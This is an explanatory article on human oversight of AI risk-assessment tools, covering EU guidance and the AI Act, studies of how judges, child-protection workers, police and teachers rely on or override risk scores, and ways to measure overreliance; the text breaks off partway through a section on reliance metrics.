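# Human Oversight of AI in Risk Assessment: Preventing Overreliance and Setting the Level of Human Intervention

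## AI-supported risk assessment and the duty of human oversight

In AI-supported risk assessment, a computer model estimates how likely a particular harm is in an individual case, to help a person decide what to do about it. The harm may be partner violence, child neglect, loan default, or a disease visible on a scan. Police forces, welfare offices, banks and hospitals use such tools, often because they have more cases than their staff can study closely.

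Human oversight keeps a person involved in AI-supported risk assessment because models make mistakes and someone has to answer for a decision that may split a family or leave a patient untreated. It works only as well as that person judges when to trust the model, since approving every result leaves errors uncorrected and disregarding every result wastes whatever the model got right. European policymakers addressed this problem through a set of questions for developers in 2019 and through law in 2024.

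### From case record to decision

Developers build a risk tool by fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes, so that features that often went with harm, such as earlier police calls or missed medical appointments, carry more weight. When a new report comes in, a member of staff enters its details and the model computes a risk score, which estimates, as a number or a band, how likely the stated harm is in that case. The software flags the case if the score reaches a threshold. The score and any flag then go to the assessor, who makes or signs the decision on the case. The assessor reads the file, perhaps calls a school or a doctor, and decides whether to visit, refer or close the case. A final decision that differs from the tool's result is called an override.

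Other people shape that decision before the assessor opens the file. Developers choose which outcome to predict and which records to use. Managers set the threshold and write the review rule, which determines which cases get light, full or double human review. After the decision, a service may run a learning loop, a routine that feeds information about past decisions back to the assessor, the tool or the rules to improve later decisions.

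Setting the threshold for flagging a case requires a value judgement. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% end in harm. Let p be the score, M the loss from a missed harm and F the loss from a false alarm, and assume for simplicity that flagging a case that would otherwise end in harm always prevents it. Leaving the case unflagged then has an expected loss of p × M, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). A service that regards a missed harm as nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag from 10% upwards. Managers have to choose and defend this ratio, because it cannot be derived from the data.

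*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags, interpret the images and decide on treatment under time pressure. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, the change in a model's performance over time. The paper calls the diagnostic work the task layer, and the auditing and monitoring the oversight layer. One person can belong to both, since the paper's example of real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a single patient. Similarly, an assessor in a welfare office uses the score and is also the first person in a position to notice that it is wrong.

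### An invented service

A hypothetical protection service receives 10,000 reports a year about people who may be in danger at home. If nobody acted, 800 of these reports would be followed by serious harm. The service's tool flags 1,500 reports, including 560 of those 800.

| Invented service, one year | Would end in serious harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 940 | 1,500 |
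| Not flagged | 240 | 8,260 | 8,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The tool misses 240 harms and raises 940 false alarms. It is right in 8,820 of 10,000 cases (88.2%), but a tool that never flagged anything would be right in 92%, because 9,200 reports would not end in serious harm. Three other ratios are more useful to an assessor. The tool finds 70% of the harms (560 of 800), 37% of its flags are correct (560 of 1,500), and 2.8% of the reports it does not flag would still end in serious harm (240 of 8,500).

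A real service could never fill in this table completely, because a visit that prevents harm also removes the evidence that harm was coming.

### Overreliance, underreliance and overconfidence

Overreliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The invented service's tool is wrong 1,180 times a year, counting both false alarms and misses, and right 8,820 times. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that assessors correct in their final decisions, so assessors who correct 236 of the 1,180 errors have a catch rate of 20%. Because real outcomes are often uncertain, a service can also test and train its assessors by mixing seeded cases, which have known answers, with real ones.

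Overconfidence means believing that the tool, or oneself, is more accurate than measurement shows. An assessor who has read "88.2% accurate" in a brochure may suppose that a flag is right almost nine times in ten, when it is right fewer than four times in ten. That mistake encourages overreliance, while overconfidence in oneself has the opposite effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that people with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in their own abilities, override outputs that were accurate or fair. Training that only lowers confidence in the tool may therefore replace overreliance with underreliance.

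Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an assessor to act on wrong advice, such as by ordering a visit on one of the 940 false alarms despite contrary evidence in the file. It can also lead an assessor to miss harm that the tool did not flag, which is the harder problem for the invented service. Someone who reads unflagged reports at random will find one missed harm in about 35 files, and the absence of a flag gives no reason to look closely at any of them.

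Bias is a tendency, so a single error is not enough to show it. An assessor who follows a wrong score when nothing in the file contradicts it has overrelied, on the definition above, but has not shown bias, because a careful colleague without any tool might have made the same decision. An auditor therefore has to look for a pattern across many decisions. How often officials defer to scores is an empirical question, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as a whole as mixed, with some operators catching machine errors and others missing them.

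### The ethics questions of 2019 and 2020

The European duty began as voluntary guidance. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". The guidelines included a list of questions for developers, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. The group published a revised version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

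| Subject | 2019 pilot list | 2020 ALTAI list |
|---|---|---|
| Task allocation | If the system is part of a work process, have you considered how to divide tasks between it and people, so that people interact with it meaningfully and keep suitable oversight and control? | No direct counterpart under human agency and oversight. A broader question covers unintended interference with the user's decision-making. |
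| Overreliance | Have you taken safeguards against overconfidence in, or overreliance on, the system in work processes? | Could the system affect human autonomy by generating overreliance by end-users? Do you have procedures to avoid this? |
| Human control | What level of human control is appropriate for this system and this use? Who is in control, and when and with what tools can that person intervene? | Is the system self-learning or autonomous? Does a human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command oversee it? Have these people had specific training? Is there a stop button or a procedure for a safe abort? |

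The revision improved the question on overreliance by splitting it in two, so that developers have to consider whether the problem could arise before listing remedies. It also removed the word "overconfidence" from that question, but ALTAI still addresses the idea in a footnote to its section on accuracy. The footnote states that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations fit the system's actual performance, so developers should communicate accuracy metrics. In a neighbouring footnote, ALTAI warns that accuracy may not be the most suitable metric, as the invented service's 88.2% figure illustrates, and recommends looking at false positives and false negatives.

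The change to the question on control is less helpful. Developers had to say which level of control was appropriate in the 2019 version, but in the 2020 version they can tick every model that applies without giving a reason. Anyone who uses ALTAI for a risk tool would do well to restore the 2019 question.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines three models of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. Human-in-command means people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

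In the invented service, an assessor who must act on each of the 10,000 reports before anything happens is in the loop. If the software closed unflagged reports by itself while a supervisor watched the figures and could reopen any of them, the supervisor would be on the loop. The director who decides that the tool may not score reports about newborns is in command. All three roles can exist in one service at the same time. An assessor is in the loop whether they click "approve" after ten seconds or investigate for a day, so the label does not determine the level of human intervention, which is how much a person must do, and is allowed to change, before a result takes effect.

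ALTAI is a non-binding self-assessment list. The expert group states in its disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

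An agency's tool stays in the category even when human assessors are involved. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the system's intended purpose.

The Act divides the duties between providers, which generally develop the tool or have someone develop it, and deployers, which use it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation can also become a provider by putting its own name on another company's high-risk system, or by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose.

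Article 14 governs the design of the system, and so falls to the provider. In the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must have a design that allows human oversight. Paragraph 4 sets out five capabilities, which the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* also counts. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
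- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The oversight measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Several schemes for setting the level of human involvement share this idea.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and, for many Annex III uses, inform the people they make decisions about.

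This division leaves a gap in how the Act addresses automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. The provider has to make it possible for assessors to be aware of the bias, mainly through the interface and the instructions. But the deployer controls the caseload, the time available per file and what happens to an assessor who wrongly overrides the tool, all of which can affect reliance. Awareness is also a modest standard, because an assessor who knows about automation bias can still approve a false alarm at the end of a long shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias, as an unsolved problem.

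Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, and those sections contain both articles. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

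The Omnibus also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they have to take measures to support its development. This duty already applies, but meeting it does not by itself satisfy Article 26, which concerns the competence and authority of the people who oversee a high-risk system.

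In the Omnibus recitals, the European Union's legislators cite the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the change. The standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, and providers who follow them will benefit from a presumption of conformity once they appear in the Official Journal. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three drafts open for public enquiry, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None was specifically about human oversight. Two months later, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the standards as yet to come.

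Official guidance is not much more developed. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 help an organisation determine whether its system is high-risk, but do not explain how to arrange oversight. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* points out that they are not binding. The Commission expects to finish them before the high-risk duties begin. Some national authorities have already issued their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide devoted to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, though it refers to the June 2024 text of the AI Act.

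### What makes oversight effective

The most developed answers to the question the Act leaves open come from research. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly mitigating risk, and derive from it four conditions a person needs to do so.

The person needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. In the invented service, an assessor who can override a score has causal power only if the override changes what happens to the family. If supervisors restore the tool's result by default, the assessor has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The person also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the case, the system and the likely effects of intervening. This knowledge need not be perfect, but an assessor who does not know that only 37% of flags are correct lacks an important part of it.

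Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, and it includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Reading thousands of unflagged reports could have a similar effect. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. An assessor whose chief aim is to avoid blame may follow every flag, because they won't be blamed for a needless visit that the computer recommended.

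According to the paper, the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an agency requires an assessor to sign but withholds the time or information needed to judge, the assessor is not an effective overseer, and the agency cannot fairly hold the assessor responsible for the result. Gaube and colleagues also warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

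The four conditions are useful for diagnosis because each suggests a different repair, but they are less useful as a test. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer knows enough if that knowledge suffices to achieve the relevant objectives, and an auditor can hardly establish this without checking whether the objectives were achieved.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

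The two papers also define the scope of oversight differently, although they share some authors. Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring system performance as a task that an overseer may have in addition to oversight. Gaube and colleagues include it as a systemic layer of oversight, in which people study many cases together and then retrain the model or redesign the work. They also add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual obligations. The wider definition is more practical for risk assessment, because an analyst with a year of outcomes might notice that the 240 misses cluster in one district, while an assessor who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing this.

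Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for instance when a family has just arrived from abroad and the tool has no records to score. Error detection means identifying inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means the person and the system together perform better than either alone.

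The invented service shows that assessors can detect a tool's errors without achieving synergy. Suppose its assessors correct 236 of the tool's 1,180 errors but also override 300 results that were right. The final decisions then contain 1,180 − 236 + 300 = 1,244 errors, more than the tool would have made alone. This count may still mislead because it treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose 60 of the corrections were missed harms, 176 were false alarms, and all 300 new errors were needless visits. If the service weights a missed harm as heavily as nine false alarms, the assessors removed 60 × 9 + 176 = 716 units of weighted error and added 300. They would have made the decisions less accurate overall but the people in the reports safer. To claim synergy, the service would also have to know how the same assessors perform without the tool.

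## What officials do with risk scores

Studies of judges, child protection workers, police officers and other professionals have found both overreliance and underreliance. Judges in Kentucky rejected most recommendations to release defendants without a cash payment, while Spanish police officers kept the computer's result in about 95% of partner-violence cases. How much assessors rely on a tool seems to depend largely on whether they have information that it lacks, and on what happens to them if they disagree with it and turn out to be wrong.

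### Experiments on pretrial release

An experiment can isolate the effect of a score by showing it to only some of the participants. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, did this for pretrial release, where an American court decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained a model on data from 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom then violated the terms of release by missing a hearing or being arrested again. The model used age, type of offence and three facts about the defendant's record. It had a 0.67 probability of ranking a randomly chosen violator above a randomly chosen non-violator, a measure known as AUC, which is comparable to that of tools used in courts.

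In June 2018, 554 members of the public each read short profiles of 25 defendants online and estimated how likely each was to violate the terms of release. One randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. Participants earned more for accurate answers, under the formula 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

| | Average accuracy reward | False positive rate |
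|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the score itself. Only 23.7% of those who saw it outperformed it over their 25 cases, and 64.1% did worse. All of these rewards are modest, since answering 50% every time earns 0.75. If the sampled defendants violated at the same 29.8% rate as the full dataset, answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant with the score.

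Participants gave the score about 61% of the weight in their estimates and matched it exactly in 40.8% of predictions. Of the 156 who described their strategy, the ten who simply followed the score earned the most (0.81 on average) and the nine who ignored it earned the least (0.77). These groups are too small to prove much on their own, but the result fits the experiment's design. Apart from race and gender, the profiles contained only the five facts the model had already used, so participants had almost nothing to add.

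Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases.

Participants also responded differently to scores for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about equally far for both. Participants also went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. In a regression, race itself did not explain these increases. Participants were reacting to earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the model had already counted.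 A child protection worker would make the same mistake by raising a family's score because of six police calls that had already increased it.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published in November 2019, reports a larger experiment that the same researchers, Green and Chen, ran that March with 1,156 participants on pretrial release and 732 on loan default. In each setting, one group worked without a score and five groups saw it in different ways. Four of the five were reliably more accurate than the group without it. The fifth, which got immediate feedback on the true outcome after every case, was not. None of the five relied on the score more when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate, and racial bias persisted in all the pretrial groups.

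A risk score can also change what people try to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked lay participants to make both predictions and decisions in a simulated government loan programme. Seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Better predictions may therefore not produce better decisions if the score leads people to neglect the programme's other purposes.

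These participants were not officials and had no training, no file to consult and no career to protect. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people combine a number with a short description than about how courts work.

### Judges who override

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The tool recommended immediate release without a cash payment for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen's summary, the share of defendants released this way rose only marginally, to 35%, and then fell back towards its original level. Judges must therefore have rejected at least 55 of every 90 such recommendations.

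Frequent overrides would be acceptable if judges were identifying the defendants whose risk the tool had scored wrongly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10%, whose results an average over all judges would have hidden, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic but uninformative events.

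Officials can also override recommendations more often for some groups than for others. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention, but that study measured who ended up in jail, after accounting for differing trends between regions, while Albright measured how judges responded to a given score. Unequal overrides at the first bail decision may not produce an equally large gap in detention, because defendants can still pay bail or get a new decision later. An auditor who checks only final outcomes could therefore miss the unequal overrides.

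Virginia used risk scores at sentencing, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges at first responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

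Part of the reason was how Virginia's judges treated young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they receive higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who gives a high-scoring 19-year-old a short sentence may agree entirely with the prediction. An auditor who counts that decision as a failure to use the tool properly is assuming that sentencing is only about risk.

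*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from showing pretrial recommendations to a single judge in a field experiment. Overall, the court evidence gives little support to either the idea that judges' discretion will reliably correct a tool's mistakes or the fear that judges will do whatever the tool recommends.

### Child protection workers

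When someone reports suspected abuse to a child protection agency in the United States, staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Unlike the participants in the online experiments, they have a fresh account of what happened to the child.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score for each referral. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to compute some scores from wrong inputs, and screeners saw misleading scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

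In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions by Allegheny screeners and interviewed some of them. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percentage points, and would have been 20 if the agency had followed the algorithm alone. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they took to be the algorithm's limitations. The study compares the screeners' decisions with the algorithm's, so it can't show whether using the tool narrowed or widened the gap.

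The strongest evidence on what officials do with risk scores comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026), a field experiment in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five workers reviewed incoming reports each weekday morning. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the teams could see scores for only one group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and each child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again.

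The tool scored children from 1 to 20 according to how likely they were to enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a probability of 48%. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's past involvement with child protection, and it did not use the current allegation. Workers knew this, and in training they had discussed cases in which the score should not decide whether to investigate. A child with no history still needs an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and a long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

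Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which neither the agency nor the tool's developers controlled. When teams could see the score, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injury fell by 21% (p = 0.068), and the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. The agency achieved this without investigating more families. Teams recorded consulting the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

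Workers also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. At every score level, they investigated almost the same share of referrals with the tool as without it. The tool did change which children they chose at a given level of risk, but an auditor who measured only how often workers agreed with the score might have concluded that it had no effect. Notes from team meetings suggest that with the family history already summed up, workers paid more attention to family structure and recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where workers had written that they were unsure.

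Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, teams investigated both groups at about the same rate. These results rest on few children, since only 170 of the children were Black and some of the groups compared contained as few as 23.

The main result also calls for caution. Grimon and Mills registered the six components of the index in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. They did not register the analysis of the worst 1% either. Repeat reports and removals to foster care showed no clear change, and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect on removals. It is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer. The study is still the best evidence that people can use a risk score to reduce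 harm without following the score closely, because it randomised real decisions and looked at what happened to the children.

### Police officers and VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén, a national system for cases of partner violence, since 2007. When a woman reports abuse, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software computes the risk that her partner will attack her again. The level of risk determines which protective measures the police should take, from occasional phone calls to close surveillance. During the period the audits covered, the protocol allowed officers to raise the level but not lower it.

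Officers seldom did so. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish algorithm auditor, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data and relied on public documents, statistics and interviews with women who had used VioGén. It concluded that officers were in practice leaving most of the decisions to a tool intended to inform them. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, also put the figure at about 95%. It described a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners after VioGén had assessed their cases. The system had rated the risk as negligible or low for 55 of them.

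These deaths show that the tool misses serious danger and that officers do not always correct it. They do not show how often this happens, because most women in the system receive a low score, and even a good tool would give some later victims a low score. The 95% agreement rate does not by itself show overreliance, because officers would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time.

An agreement rate reveals little about how well assessors choose which results to change. In the invented protection service, the tool leaves 8,500 of 10,000 reports unflagged, and 240 of those would end in serious harm. Suppose assessors may only add flags and, like officers in Spain, they change 5% of all results. They would then add flags to 500 reports, and their agreement rate would be 95%. They would find about 14 of the 240 missed harms if they chose the reports at random, but could find most of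 them if they chose well.

The one-way rule also prevents even the best assessors from correcting any of the tool's 940 false alarms, so their catch rate could not exceed 240 out of 1,180, or about 20%. Spain may reasonably accept that limit, because needless protection is much less bad than a death. But officers who know they can't lower an exaggerated score may give high scores less thought.

### Hiring, lending and marking

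A hiring or lending tool can discriminate without any single recommendation looking wrong. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove its bias.

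Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own preferences still influenced them. In interviews, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override the system. The professionals might have been able to recognise discrimination from a table of results for a hundred applicants, but a reviewer comparing two candidates has no such table.

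Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, June 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. It was 8 in one version, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the proposed mark, and others that an AI system had. Only this label differed between these groups, so the experiment tests deference to AI rather than AI's performance.

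Teachers who saw a harsh mark labelled as a colleague's ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who saw the same mark labelled as an AI system's. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, location and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

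The teachers' failure to fully correct a colleague's mark matters as much as the effect of the label. The proposed mark was three points too low, and the teachers had the right answers in front of them. A service that found its assessors leaving mistakes uncorrected might blame deference to AI when part of the problem was a reluctance to depart from any proposed number.

If the difference between harsh and lenient marks carries over to risk assessment, assessors might be slower to clear a family the tool has wrongly flagged than to question a wrongly reassuring result, because a false alarm is also a harsh judgement about a person. But marking differs from risk assessment, and an assessor who clears a family may fear much worse consequences than a teacher who raises a mark, so the 22% figure can't be assumed to apply to a welfare office.

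The effect appeared most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Even so, familiarity with computers does not guarantee better oversight. The proposed explanation, that teachers credited the AI system with competence and responsibility, is less well supported. Teachers rated the system on these qualities after seeing and correcting the mark, and on average they rated its ability below a colleague's. People may therefore leave a system's errors in place even when they say they distrust it.

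### Why the findings differ

Some findings seem to conflict because the studies make different comparisons. Allegheny's screeners reduced the racial gap that the algorithm would have produced alone. In Colorado, the algorithm seems to have reduced a racial gap in the workers' own decisions. Both can be true because a tool and its users may be biased in different ways. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, participants' responses to a score added a new racial difference. An agency has to measure which of these effects occurs in its own work, using a comparison that includes decisions made without the tool.

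Differences in information probably explain more of the disagreement about accuracy. The online participants saw the model's inputs in another form, and when they departed from the score, they mostly made things worse. The Colorado workers heard an allegation that the tool never received. Screeners in Allegheny could compare a faulty score with the report and the family's records, which may be how they noticed that something was wrong. But private information is not enough. Judges see defendants in person and hear from lawyers, yet most of those in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The extra information can help a judge notice something relevant, but it can also be distracting.

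Judges resisted their tool while Spanish officers accepted theirs, perhaps because each group usually chose the decision that was easier to defend. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public criticism, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. Kentucky's tool recommended release, which exposed judges to this criticism. A Spanish officer who accepts a low score can point to the protocol if something goes wrong, while raising the score creates work for colleagues. This is an interpretation, and Kentucky offers some evidence against a simple version of it, since judges there could also have defended a release by pointing to the tool.

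The evidence on whether a heavy workload makes assessors lean on the score is weaker, because none of these studies varied the caseload at random. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on a recommendation or prompt people to fall back on their own judgement. Workers in Colorado made quick decisions without becoming mechanical, but they worked in groups, had to agree unanimously, and used a tool that saved them from piecing together a family's history. Grimon and Mills report that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, though the agency did not assign workers to teams at random. An agency that gives the same score to one person working alone through a long list should not expect the same result.

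## Measuring overreliance and overconfidence

An auditor checking whether assessors rely too heavily on a tool needs four facts about each case: the assessor's judgement before seeing the tool's result, the result itself, the final decision and the correct answer. A service that stores only the tool's result and the final decision can calculate how often its assessors override the tool, but not whether they override it when it is wrong.

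### Why an override rate is not enough

The same override rate can result from good or bad decisions, as can the Spanish officers' 95% agreement rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override.

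The arithmetic behind this follows from the definitions that Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use. With everything measured as a share of all cases:

final accuracy = tool's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

Assessors improve on the tool only if they make more correct overrides than wrong ones, and the override rate counts both together. In the hypothetical protection service, where the tool is right 88.2% of the time, an override rate of 6.2% could result in a final accuracy anywhere from 82.0%, if every override is wrong, to 94.4%, if every override is correct.

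Final accuracy can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a change to the system can raise accuracy merely by making people follow more of its recommendations. A manager might then mistake assessors' deference to the system for better judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight either, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

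### Recording the first judgement

An assessor who agrees with a correct AI result may have recognised that it was correct, or may have reached the same view unaided. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. In their method, people therefore decide both before and after seeing the AI system's advice.

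Suppose the invented service audits 1,000 cases in this way. In each case, assessors decide whether to act, and they enter a first judgement before they see the software's score. Assume for now that the auditor knows the right answer in every case, and that no assessor changes a first judgement that the score supports.

| Invented audit: tool's result | First judgement | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
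| Right | Right | Right | 762 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (switched) | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (did not switch) | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (held firm) | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (gave way) | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 38 |

The tool is right in 882 of 1,000 cases. The assessors' first judgements are right in 842 cases and their final decisions in 884. They override the tool 62 times, and 32 of those overrides are correct. Their final decisions are therefore right in two more cases than the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

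The final decision matched the tool's result in the other 938 cases, and only the assessor's first judgement distinguishes justified agreement from overreliance. Agreement was justified in 852 cases, because the assessor had already reached the right answer in 762 and used the tool's result to correct a mistake in 90. In another 48, the assessor gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one, which is the clearest evidence of overreliance.

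The remaining 38 cases count as overreliance in the broad sense of following a tool when it is wrong, but the assessor had made the same mistake before seeing the score. Lowering assessors' trust in the tool would do little to prevent these errors, because their initial judgments were also wrong. The assessors would need better information or more skill.

### Catch rate, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

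Assessors in the audit corrected 32 of the tool's 118 errors:

catch rate = corrected tool errors / all tool errors = 32 / 118 = 27%

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that leave out cases in which the first judgement and the tool agree. Relative AI reliance is the share of an assessor's correctable mistakes that the assessor fixes by following the tool:

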